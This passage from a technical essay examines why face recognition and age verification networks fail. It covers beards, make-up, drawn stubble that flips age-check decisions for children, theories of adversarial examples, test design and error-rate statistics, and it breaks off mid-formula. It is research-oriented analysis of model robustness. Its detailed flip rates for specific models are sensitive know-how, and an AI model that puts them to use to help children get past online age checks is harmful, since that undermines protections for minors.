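Another part of the experiment also suggests a shortcut. The researchers trained some networks on men who each appeared in only one style, always shaven or always bearded, so the beard helped narrow down who a man could be, just as head direction did in Kortylewski and colleagues' experiment. These networks always did worse than networks trained on pictures of each man in both styles. They may have learned to treat the beard as part of the person, although the greater variety of pictures per man in the other group could also explain the difference.

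The networks in all these beard tests predate 2025, so the exact rates are historical.

### Make-up and painted faces

Make-up doesn't change the shape of the face, and its effect on verification is smaller. *OODFace* (2024) tested 19 networks on a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild with added make-up. Accuracy fell from 99.50% to 98.97% for ArcFace, from 99.83% to 99.67% for AdaFace and from 99.23% to 98.30% for FaceNet. Their error rates roughly doubled, but all three started below 1%. Changing the apparent age of the faces lowered accuracy more, to about 96.4% for ArcFace.

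Make-up applied to resemble a particular person is a harder problem. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) tested a commercial system on photographs of such impersonations and concluded that they might seriously affect its security. If the make-up imitates the target's features well enough, the network may not be relying on a shortcut. It may be responding to the right part of the face, and people might make the same mistake.

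*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested computed patterns painted on volunteers' faces. The networks averaged 99.5% accuracy on the volunteers without make-up. The patterns remained relatively effective against networks based on FaceNet and those trained on synthetic faces. Larger networks and vision transformers still scored above 90%, because the patterns often moved the similarity score towards the threshold but not past it. Several volunteers said their phones no longer recognised them, but this does not show which part of the phone's system failed.

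If patterns computed to cause errors have a limited effect on larger networks, a mark drawn without computation probably has less, at least on the identity the network assigns. Researchers still study make-up, however. *AIFR* (2026) is a method for recovering identity features from portraits to which an image generator has added make-up.

### Age verification is a different task

Simple marks have a much larger effect when a model estimates age. An age verification model estimates an age from one photograph and checks whether the estimate reaches a limit. It does not compare two faces, so the results below don't directly show whether a drawn moustache would hide someone's identity.

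Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, set the age limit at 13, a common minimum on social media. They tested seven models on children's photographs from three public datasets, UTKFace, Adience and FairFace. MiVOLO, ViT-Age and FairFace (a model with the same name as the dataset) were built to analyse faces. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 are image-and-text models that developers had adapted to classify age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are general models that answer questions about pictures, and the researchers asked them for an age.

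Software used the positions of each face's features to draw beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick on it. The drawings were deliberately crude, to approximate what a child could do with a marker or cosmetics. The original and altered pictures differ only in the drawing.

The main measure is the flip rate, the share of correct underage decisions that become wrong after the change:

flip rate = (children judged under 13 before and 13 or older after) / (children judged under 13 before)

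The researchers also repeated the test with an image generator, which produced more realistic changes. The table shows averages over all models and datasets.

| Change | Flip rate, drawn | Change in estimated age, drawn | Flip rate, generated | Change in estimated age, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble or beard | 20.8% | +2.9 years | 36.3% | +6.5 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | +1.6 years | 8.8% | +1.3 years |
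| Eye make-up | 4.8% | −0.2 years | 9.8% | +0.8 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | +0.1 years | 15.7% | +2.3 years |

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that greater realism can make the models more vulnerable. This is plausible for the moustache, because the drawn version barely affected the estimates. But an image generator may also change the skin or jaw when it adds hair, so the generated pictures are weaker evidence than the drawn ones about the effect of facial hair alone.

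### Which models and which children

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Drawn stubble flipped 61.0% of MiVOLO's correct decisions on UTKFace, 61.4% on FairFace and 42.5% on Adience. SigLIP2 was the most sensitive to lipstick, with flip rates of 17.8% to 39.5%. LLaVA-1.6 was the least affected overall, with stubble flipping 7.3% of its correct decisions on UTKFace and at most 1.4% on the other two datasets.

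LLaVA-1.6 also had the smallest average error on unaltered photographs, 3.2 years, but accuracy does not guarantee robustness. ViT-Age had an average error of 3.3 years, yet stubble flipped 37.3% of its correct decisions on UTKFace. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.6's training data or architecture may explain the difference, but did not test either. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

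The flip rate counts only correct decisions that become wrong. On UTKFace, a drawn moustache flipped 0.6% of MiVOLO's correct decisions about children but also corrected about a third of the wrong ones, so the share of children judged correctly rose from 80.4% to 86.7%. The model's age estimates also became slightly younger on average, so it evidently does not follow a simple rule that hair on the upper lip means an adult.

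On the FairFace dataset, the researchers also compared children by race and gender, averaging over the models. Stubble flipped 24.0% of correct decisions for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for White and 13.9% for East Asian children. Lipstick affected Black children most, flipping 11.4% of correct decisions.

Girls had higher flip rates than boys for all four changes. The difference was largest for eye make-up (4.8% for girls and 2.4% for boys) and lipstick (10.2% and 7.8%). For stubble the rates were 19.2% and 17.9%, and for the moustache 2.0% and 1.9%. The paper gives no margins of error for these comparisons, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. A group can also have a higher flip rate because its original estimates are closer to 13, even if the drawing adds the same number of years to both groups' estimates.

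The experiment did not test real make-up or marks drawn on real faces, though Sarridis and colleagues cite a press report about a child who passed an online age check with a fake moustache. They caution that deployed systems may combine the photograph with other signals, such as account activity, so a wrong estimate from the face does not necessarily let a child through. One of their datasets groups children aged 8 to 13 together, so a few of the decisions counted as wrong there may be right.

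### Sound evidence that is easy to fake

Facial hair is connected with age because growing up causes it, whereas the lamp in Nora's photographs had no connection with who she was. An age model that treats stubble as a sign of adulthood has learned something true, and it will usually do better on ordinary photographs than one that ignores it.

In their introduction, Sarridis and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it predicts the answer in training without a causal link to it. They treat facial hair separately, as an attribute that has a causal link but is unsafe to rely on because people can easily alter it. By the definition used here, the dependence on stubble is not clearly a shortcut, since a designer would want an age model to use facial hair as part of its evidence. The dependence can still meet all four conditions from the first section, with age in place of identity: stubble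 occurs in normal photographs, drawing it does not change the child's age, the decision changes, and the model learned the dependence in training.

Getting older causes facial hair to grow, but drawing on stubble with a marker does not make anyone older. Stubble is reliable evidence of age as long as growing up is practically the only way to get it, and it quickly becomes less reliable once people can fake it.

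Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of users aged 13 or over have visible facial hair and that 0.1% of younger children appear to have it. Seeing facial hair then multiplies the odds that a user is at least 13 by 300. If another 1% of the children draw convincing stubble, the correct factor falls to 30/1.1, or about 27. If 10% do, it falls to about 3. A model trained on ordinary photographs would still use a factor of 300.

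Training on more ordinary photographs would only reinforce the link between beards and age, because real beards belong almost entirely to older people. The training data has to include children with drawn stubble, as in a mitigation experiment by Sarridis and colleagues, or the designer has to decide in advance that the model should give facial hair less weight. That decision depends on how the model will be used. Software that sorts family photographs by age can rely on beards because nobody gains by fooling it, but a child who has to pass an age check to open an account has a reason to draw one.

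## Do ordinary errors and deliberate attacks have the same cause?

Drawn stubble fools an age model because the model relies on facial hair, and that reliance can also cause accidental errors. It is less obvious whether engineered perturbations, such as computed pixel patterns, exploit the same kind of reliance. If they do, a defence against them might also protect against errors caused by ordinary features such as beards or lighting, and vice versa.

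Good evidence links engineered perturbations to errors under random pixel noise, at least in networks that classify objects. The evidence for a link with lighting, background and other ordinary features is much weaker, and little of it comes from face recognition.

### From random noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that tiny perturbations can fool a network simply because it also makes some errors in random noise. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and add a random number to every pixel value, drawn each time from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Suppose the network gets a fraction p of these noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as in a linear model, its distance from the original photograph is

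d = −s · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula holds because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has.

The length of the noise grows with the number of pixels. A colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so typical noise has a length of s√37,632, or about 194s. If the network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary is 2.33s away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise is about 83 times as long as that, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary, so it rarely crosses. An attacker who computes the right direction can reach the boundary with a change of length 2.33s. Reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million would move the boundary out to only 4.75s.

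Ford and colleagues tested this on networks that classify small pictures of ten kinds of objects (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and larger photographs of everyday things (ImageNet). They found the noise level that produced errors 1% of the time, then ran a worst-case search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction, but individual pictures can deviate from it. For a photograph of a panda, noise made the network classify it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts that error at a distance of 0.246. The search found it at 0.189 and a different error at only 0.024.

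### Where the argument stops applying

If the boundary is curved, the nearest error can be closer or farther away than the formula predicts. Ford and colleagues found such an exception in a network for handwritten digits. Training on engineered perturbations had made it more robust to small changes but not to noise.

A weaker result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network gets a fraction p of the noisy copies wrong, and p is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s · Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about bell-curve distributions. The bound applies only to the noisy copies and doesn't establish how close the original photograph is to an error.

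Verification compares two photographs. If the reference photograph and the threshold are fixed, the theorem still applies to noisy copies of the other photograph. The flat-boundary formula may not apply, because the similarity of two embeddings is not a linear function of the pixels. A published false accept rate cannot be used as p, because it is measured over pairs of photographs of different people, while p is the share among noisy copies of one photograph.

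The argument also assumes that the noise changes each pixel independently, but a lamp changes thousands of pixels together. A network could fail under 1% of lighting conditions and almost never under pixel noise, or the other way round, so neither error rate determines the other.

The formula also applies to the lighting parameters. Zhang and colleagues used nine, so a random change has a typical length of about 3s, and a flat boundary with 1% errors is still 2.33s away. The shortest damaging change is therefore not much shorter than a typical random one. Searching still helps, because a random change crosses the boundary only once in 100 tries and a chosen one crosses it every time. This fits the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between random lighting and lighting chosen by search.

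### Fragile features that really predict the label

Ford and colleagues' argument concerns where the errors lie. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) try to explain what the network has learned that makes these errors possible. They claim that attacks alter features that predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse.

Their definition uses two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any number computed from the image, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

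average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, but ordinary training rewards the network for using it all the same.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues assigned a wrong class to each CIFAR-10 training picture. They adjusted the pixels slightly until a trained classifier chose that class, then relabelled the picture to match. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

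The adjustments might have added a trace of visible cat features to the pictures labelled "cat", so in another version the researchers gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call dogs cats in the test. The new network still got 43.7% of the test pictures right, so the nearly invisible patterns must contain information about the real classes.

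This could also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data probably learn similar fragile features. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned the most were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often.

The definition of a useful but non-robust feature doesn't specify which changes the adversary may make. If the adversary may move a lamp or draw stubble with a marker, then the shading in Nora's studio photographs and stubble as a sign of age are both such features of the training set. Shortcut learning and vulnerability to engineered perturbations would then both result from training that rewards the network for using anything that predicts the label.

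This parallel has limits. The fragile patterns in the experiment also helped classify new test photographs, whereas the lamp is no help outside the training set. Ilyas and colleagues tested only small pixel changes to images of objects. They also accept that attacks can have other causes, and cite perturbations built by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit such patterns.

### More features than the network has room for

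Two more recent papers explain the vulnerability by the way networks store features. A network may have to represent more features than it has internal values. It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of those values and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the strength of feature j in the picture, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum over all other features is interference. An ordinary photograph contains few of the possible features, so the interference stays small. But an attacker can add a little of many features at once. In a made-up example, 100 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. Strengthening each by 0.1 adds 0.005 of interference per feature, or 0.5 in total.

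In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 values and reconstruct them. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable to attack, and training networks on engineered perturbations made them store fewer features.

Their evidence from a real network, ResNet-18, is indirect because they could not control its superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to separate a network's internal values into individual features. The autoencoder reconstructed the values more accurately for robust versions of ResNet-18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last layer from about 126 to 351.

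*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) calculated the most damaging perturbations for small linear networks from the overlaps between class directions. A search found nearly the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence, because a successful search in a linear network can hardly find anything else. A more informative result is that the share of attacks that worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements of features became more alike. The paper also reports the predicted patterns in vision transformers trained on photographs of objects, mostly in ones with a deliberately narrowed layer.

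Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues describe it as a sufficient but not necessary cause that complements other explanations. This more modest claim fits the evidence better, since neither paper shows how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

The results of Ilyas and colleagues are compatible with superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the fragile patterns are interfering combinations of useful features, which would explain why a new network could learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues also found that a network became much more robust when it was trained normally on data filtered to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses. They conclude that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. But a network trained on filtered data may also have fewer features to store, so superposition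 could explain this result too.

The accounts differ more on whether ordinary errors and attacks have the same cause. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an attack exploits a feature that predicts the label, as a misleading lamp does. In the superposition account, an attack combines features in ways that natural pictures never do. This could explain why a computed pixel pattern works, but not why an everyday beard causes a false accept.

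Face recognition networks could be especially crowded, because ArcFace training gives each of 85,000 people a direction in a 512-dimensional space, where only 512 directions can all be at right angles to each other. But verification does not use these directions, and neither paper tested whether the crowding makes embeddings easier to attack.

### Face photographs just across the boundary

The experiment on a common cause in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* uses faces, but its networks recognise attributes rather than identity. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 40 attributes in CelebA, such as a goatee or a big nose. On average, the networks got 9.2% of test decisions wrong.

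The researchers then took 1,000 training photographs and changed each one along a computed direction until the network's decision flipped. An imperceptible change corrected nearly 73% of the wrong decisions. Based on the paper's counts, the same method reversed only about 37% of the correct decisions.

Many ordinary errors therefore lie just past the boundary that an attacker pushes an image across. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' view that accidents and attacks can reach the same region of errors. The result does not show why a photograph falls there. The cause could be misleading light, or it could be a vague or mistaken label, since people may disagree about what counts as a big nose. The researchers did not vary these causes separately.

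Many of the errors persisted during further training. After two passes through the training data, 2,918 wrong decisions could be corrected by an imperceptible change to the photograph. When training had finished, 1,639 of these (56%) were still wrong and still correctable, while 1,048 (36%) had become right. This surprised the researchers because a minor adjustment to the network should have corrected such errors. The errors may have persisted because moving the decision boundary for one photograph also moves it for similar ones with a different label.

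Perturbations computed for one attribute rarely affected the network for another, but 26% of those that reversed a decision about a goatee also reversed the "no beard" decision. This fits the idea that attacks carry over between networks that have learned related features. The networks date from 2016, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

### Can a detector for one kind recognise the other?

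Another way to look for a connection is to train a detector on one kind of adversarial picture and test it on another. Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this with pictures of objects. Their natural examples were misclassified photographs collected by Hendrycks and colleagues, and cropped versions of them. They made engineered examples with three standard attacks, and used 3,000 pictures of each type and 3,000 ordinary ones.

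The detectors had to separate adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. Those trained on one natural collection reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the other, but only 0.52 to 0.65 on engineered perturbations, not far above chance. Detectors trained on engineered perturbations transferred somewhat better to natural examples, with AUCs from 0.45 to 0.76.

Agarwal and colleagues see a possible connection in these results, but most scores across the two kinds are too low to support more than a weak one. Even the high scores between the two natural collections are doubtful evidence, because one collection is an edited version of the other. The ordinary pictures also came from a different source, so a detector could have learned to recognise where a picture came from.

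A low detector score does not rule out a common cause either, because the detector measures only visible or statistical traces in the picture. A lamp and a pixel pattern could trigger the same weakness in a face recognition network but leave quite different traces.

### Does robustness carry over?

If ordinary errors and attacks had the same cause, training that removes one should also reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that this holds for some kinds of image change. Training on engineered perturbations made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to noise and blur, and training on noisy images gave some protection against engineered perturbations.

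Fog and low contrast gave the opposite result. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network got 85.7% of pictures right, while the one trained on engineered perturbations got 55.3%. This is plausibly because low contrast shrinks real differences between objects to the size of the changes that the second network learned to ignore.

Training on noise also barely improved an ImageNet network's accuracy under changed brightness, from 68.6% to 68.8%. Even its robustness to noise was narrow. The network classified 57% of heavily noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% of the same pictures after JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

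Other researchers disagree about the overall effect. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training on engineered perturbations can strongly reduce robustness to common image corruptions, again especially fog and contrast. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) concludes that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Ford and colleagues' results for noise make that conclusion seem too strong as a general rule, but independence is a sensible default assumption for an untested change.

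Training on natural changes to images may also help against engineered ones more than the reverse. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, adjusted each kind of change so that it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. On five datasets of animals, cars and other objects, training on engineered perturbations lowered accuracy on naturally altered pictures, while training on distorted or partly covered pictures improved accuracy on pictures with either kind of change.

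An attack that lowers accuracy by 10 points is mild, so the result does not show that such training would stop a strong one. Training on engineered perturbations also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures in four of the five datasets, which may explain part of the loss on altered ones.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that improving one kind of robustness can directly harm the other. They analyse a simple linear model with separate core and spurious features. A similar conflict could arise in face recognition, as with Nora's lamp. Reversing the lamp's shading takes a large change to many pixels, so training against tiny pixel changes would do little to stop the network from using the lamp. Such training could make the network rely on the lamp more if the finer details of the face are easier to disturb.

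*Robust Training Using Natural Transformation* (2021) makes the related point that a limit on the size of pixel changes does not capture real variations such as a change in lighting. A defence that covers only small pixel changes therefore does not account for the same face under different lighting.

The most direct evidence on face recognition comes from *OODFace*, which covers 30 kinds of ordinary change, from fog and camera noise to age and head pose. *OODFace* also examines ten models with defences such as training on engineered perturbations or transforming the input. These defences brought limited gains in robustness to ordinary changes. Across the 19 standard networks, those that were more accurate on unaltered photographs tended to do better on changes of appearance, such as age and pose, but not on corruptions such as noise and blur. Robustness to one kind of ordinary change is therefore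 a poor guide to robustness to another.

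## How can one find out which feature caused a failure?

A network that copes with one ordinary change may fail on another, so investigators have to test each suspected feature separately. The most reliable test is to change only that feature and count how many decisions change. Detectors of unusual images and maps of the pixels that affect a score can suggest which feature to test, but they can't replace the test.

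### A test in seven steps

1. Set the match threshold on people who do not appear in the rest of the test, then keep it fixed.
2. Make controlled pairs for the suspected feature.
3. Show both versions to human viewers and confirm that they still see the same person.
4. Change the feature in one photograph of a pair, then in both.
5. Do this for genuine pairs and for impostor pairs.
6. Try random values of the feature, then search for the most damaging value.
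7. Repeat the comparison on real photographs that differ in the feature.

If researchers instead reset the threshold after each change to keep false accepts at 1%, a rise in impostor scores will look like a rise in false rejects. This probably happened in the 2018 experiment with black bands across the eyes. Setting the threshold with separate people prevents quirks of the test faces from influencing it.

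In the second step, editing software may change more than the feature. Investigators can check for this by running a photograph through the software without requesting a change and measuring how far the similarity score moves. The edit may also cause a failure before the recognition network receives the picture. Goswami and colleagues found that only about 60% of their distorted faces passed a standard face detector. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) distinguish errors in acquiring an image from errors in matching it. Aligning both versions with the original photograph's landmarks removes one source of error before matching.

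The third step matters because a rejection is correct if the edit has turned the face into someone else's. It also helps with the diagnosis, because if viewers can no longer match the edited photograph to another picture of the person, the edit has probably hidden evidence that any system would need.

The sixth step includes a search because random sampling can miss rare failures, as it did with the simulated faces. But a search picks the value that harms recognition most on the photographs it is given, so investigators should count the errors that value causes on photographs of other people. Otherwise they will overestimate how harmful it is in general.

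Mansfield and Wayman did not accept artificial or altered images as good practice for measuring performance. They conceded that such images improve internal validity, the confidence that the feature under study caused a difference. But the images also lower external validity, so the result may not hold in real use. Edited photographs are therefore suitable for finding which feature caused a failure, but real photographs are needed to show whether that feature matters in practice.

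### An example with invented counts

Suppose investigators suspect that a network relies on light from a lamp to the left of the face. They set the match threshold to give 1% false accepts on people who are not in the test, then test 1,000 genuine and 1,000 impostor pairs, with nobody appearing in more than one pair. They relight one photograph in each pair as if the lamp were on the left, then relight both.

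| Pairs | Photographs relit | Correct before | Became wrong | Became right | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | One | 960 | 90 | 10 | 880 |
| Genuine | Both | 960 | 25 | 21 | 956 |
| Impostor | One | 990 | 3 | 5 | 992 |
| Impostor | Both | 990 | 42 | 2 | 950 |

The table reports flips in both directions because they can offset each other in the totals. When both photographs of a genuine pair have the new light, accuracy falls only from 96.0% to 95.6%, but 46 decisions change.

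If the lamp had no systematic effect, a flip would be equally likely in either direction. With 46 flips, a split of 25 to 21 could easily occur by chance. For impostor pairs with the lamp in both photographs, the split is 42 to 2, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in ten billion tests. The false accept rate rises by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 5.3 points.

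Relighting one of two photographs of the same person makes the match fail, and relighting both restores it. The relit photograph must therefore still contain enough evidence to identify the person. The same relighting also makes photographs of different people match. These results suggest that the network has learned to use lighting as a shortcut for identifying people.

By the same reasoning as for beards, a change that only hid part of the face would probably have made genuine pairs hard to match but had little effect on impostor pairs. A gap in the training data can produce the same pattern. Human viewers can help to tell which is the cause, because they should still recognise a face that is only hard for the network because its training data lacked similar examples. Training a second network with the missing examples is a stronger test, as the experiment with missing profile pictures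 showed.

### When poor images resemble each other

A shared feature that raises impostor similarity does not always indicate a shortcut. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) found in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that very poor photographs of different people have similar embeddings.

They had expected each degraded picture to move towards the boundaries between people, independently of other degraded pictures. To test this, they corrupted 10% of 10,000 training faces with blur, rotation, lower resolution or coverings, then used software to group similar embeddings. One group was more than 100 times as large as any other, and it contained the unrecognisable faces. The same happened with faces that a detector had found in ordinary photographs.

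Visual likeness cannot fully explain why these faces group together, because some were blurred, some dark and some partly covered. In ten training runs, the unrecognisable faces of different people were about as close to each other as two good photographs of one person, and about as far from recognisable faces as two strangers' faces are from each other.

The network may therefore match two poor photographs of strangers but fail to match a poor photograph of someone with a good one of the same person. The lamp in the invented example would cause the same pattern of errors if it left the faces too dark to recognise.

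This failure is closer to a coverage gap than to a shortcut, because the networks had trained mostly on recognisable faces and had little chance to learn a link between blur and identity. Deng and colleagues suspect that it happens because face recognition requires fine distinctions, and strong degradation takes a picture outside the range the network was trained on. They found similar clusters in networks that recognise people by their whole bodies or match items of clothing.

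Researchers already knew that poor images can have embeddings close to zero in length, but this doesn't affect the score, because cosine similarity ignores length. The embeddings in the cluster that Deng and colleagues found point in similar directions, which does affect the score.

They turned the finding into a recognisability score:

e = 1 − (u · f)

Here f is the embedding of a photograph, u is the average embedding of the unrecognisable faces, and both have length 1. A low score means the photograph lies close to the cluster. If either photograph in a pair scored below 0.60, the system returned "unsure", which counted as no match.

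On a difficult test with single photographs, refusing to match pairs with unrecognisable faces cut false rejects from 45.4% to 18.9% at a rate of one false accept in 100,000. The refused pairs included strangers with very high similarity scores. Without those pairs, a lower threshold gives the same false accept rate and rejects fewer genuine matches. Unrecognisable faces must therefore have caused many of the highest scores between strangers. At one false accept in 1,000, false rejects fell only from 7.1% to 6.7%, so the cluster matters mainly at strict settings.

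Chai, Ng and colleagues later confirmed the basic result on very small pictures in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (2023). Many hard-to-recognise faces lay close to the unrecognisable ones. The networks in both studies predate 2025, so investigators should check whether a current network has a cluster of unrecognisable faces before they rely on the score.

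Two more tests can separate a shortcut from this effect. One is to calculate the recognisability scores of the altered photographs, because the cluster can't explain errors on photographs that stay far from it. The other is to alter the two photographs of an impostor pair differently, for example by lighting one from the left with a lamp and blurring the other. A shortcut based on the lamp should not make such a pair more similar, but the cluster should if both changes are strong enough.

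| Cause | Genuine, one changed | Genuine, both changed | Impostor, both changed alike | Impostor, changed differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Similarity falls | Recovers | Rises | Does not rise |
| Lost evidence or coverage gap | Falls | Stays low | Changes little | Changes little |
| Cluster of unrecognisable faces | Falls | Recovers | Rises | Rises |

These are expected patterns, and real failures may combine them. A coverage gap is the hardest to classify because strong changes of an unfamiliar kind may push faces into the cluster. Only milder changes would then produce the pattern in the second row.

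The cluster is an unlikely explanation for the earlier results on beards. Pairs of men with large beards had more false accepts on MORPH, but Deng and colleagues found recognisability scores above 0.8 for most photographs in that collection. Scores below 0.60 were very rare in every group they examined. However, they did not report scores by facial hair, and they used different networks.

### How many pairs are enough?

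A test with no false accepts does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent impostor pairs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

NIST (2015) illustrates the formula with ten error-free trials, after which the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that the false accept rate is below one in 10,000 requires 29,956 pairs without an error. Mansfield and Wayman's approximation, the "Rule of 3", sets the limit at 3/N and so requires 30,000 pairs. If there were one false accept, the test would need about 47,000.

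Measuring the rate takes more pairs than showing that it is low. The "Rule of 30", which Mansfield and Wayman also describe, requires at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. At one false accept in 10,000, getting 30 errors takes about 300,000 independent pairs.

Impostor pairs are fully independent only if no person appears in more than one of them. A group of n people therefore gives n/2 independent pairs, and 30,000 pairs require 60,000 people. Comparing everybody with everybody else takes far fewer people, since 246 people with one photograph each form 30,135 pairs. But one person's unusually ordinary face or very poor photograph can then affect all 245 pairs that include them.

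Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, calculate how much this matters. If G people have equally many photographs, the variance of the measured false accept rate is

[2V + 4(G − 2)C] / [G(G − 1)]

V is the variance of the error rate between two people. C is the covariance between two error rates that have one person in common, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If C is zero, the formula gives the same result as for independent pairs. But the term with C grows with the number of people, because each person takes part in more comparisons. With 246 people, even a correlation of 1% (C = 0.01V) makes the variance 5.9 times as large, so the 30,135 pairs give only as much precision as about 5,100 independent ones.

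A test with no errors also provides no information about C. In that case, the method Fogliato and colleagues recommend sets the number of independent pairs to half the number of people. With 246 people and no false accepts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is then 3.0%. It would be 0.013% if all 30,135 pairs counted as independent.

The 3.0% is deliberately cautious. Mansfield and Wayman note that comparing everybody with everybody reduces the uncertainty even though the comparisons share people, so the right limit is probably between the two figures. But the test cannot support a claim of fewer than one false accept in 10,000.

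An analysis that ignores which photographs show the same person can also find a difference where there is none. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five photographs each. Several common methods gave confidence intervals so narrow that a user might have concluded that one algorithm was worse. Similarly, a hundred edited versions of one photograph provide less evidence than photographs of a hundred people.

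### Does a change affect some groups more?

An error rate averaged over everyone can hide a feature that causes errors mainly in one group. In *Fair SA*, Joshi, Suau and colleagues (2022) looked for such effects with sensitivity analysis, gradually strengthening a change to the images and recording how the errors grew.

They applied nine changes, including exposure, saturation, blur, rotation and JPEG compression, to about 20,000 CelebA photographs. At each strength of a change, they calculated the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 1% for people with one of CelebA's 40 attributes, such as pale skin or a hat, and subtracted the share for everyone else. They then plotted this difference against strength and took the area under the curve, which is positive if the change favours people with the attribute and negative if it favours everyone else.

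On unaltered images, the four networks performed almost equally well for some groups. Increasing the exposure put people with pale skin at a disadvantage and favoured people with black hair or bushy eyebrows. A plausible reason is that overexposure removes detail from light areas first. Across all the alterations, the differences were largest for people with hats, blond hair or rosy cheeks.

OpenFace had the smallest differences on unaltered photographs but the largest on altered ones. A fairness test that used only unaltered photographs would therefore have ranked the networks misleadingly.

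Joshi and colleagues ran a second test, called self-matching, in which each altered photograph had to match its own original. The two images differ only in the alteration, so differences in expression or age between them cannot affect the result. Strong blur and compression favoured young people in this test. They suggest that blur removes details, such as wrinkles, that may help a network recognise older people.

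Of the networks tested, FaceNet had the smallest differences between groups in verification but the largest in self-matching. A change can move one group's embeddings further without pushing more of its genuine pairs below the threshold, so self-matching can't replace a test with two different photographs of each person.

A small difference between groups may also mean that the network fails for everyone. As motion blur increased, FaceNet's bias in self-matching first rose and then fell, probably because by then FaceNet could hardly match any pictures. The signed area has a similar weakness, since it can be close to zero if dark exposure harms a group and bright exposure helps it.

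*Fair SA* cannot distinguish a shortcut from a loss of identifying detail. It altered only one photograph in each pair, so it did not test whether the same change in both photographs makes strangers look alike to the network. It also reports the acceptance rate at 1% false accepts rather than at one fixed threshold, which mixes changes in genuine scores with changes in impostor scores.

Making many comparisons also produces false positives. Nine changes, 40 attributes and four networks give 1,440 combinations. If none of the changes had any real effect on group differences, about 72 combinations would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Investigators should therefore confirm a surprising result on new people. The networks in this study are also out of date, so its rankings should not be treated as current.

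### A detector inside the network

The methods described so far need many photographs with a known change. Goswami and colleagues instead tried to detect a harmful change in a single photograph, using the responses of the network's hidden layers, which lie between the picture and the embedding.

They first passed 40,000 ordinary frontal faces through VGG-Face and calculated the average response of each layer. For a new photograph, they measured how far each layer's response lies from its average:

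distance = Σ |r − m| / (|r| + |m|)

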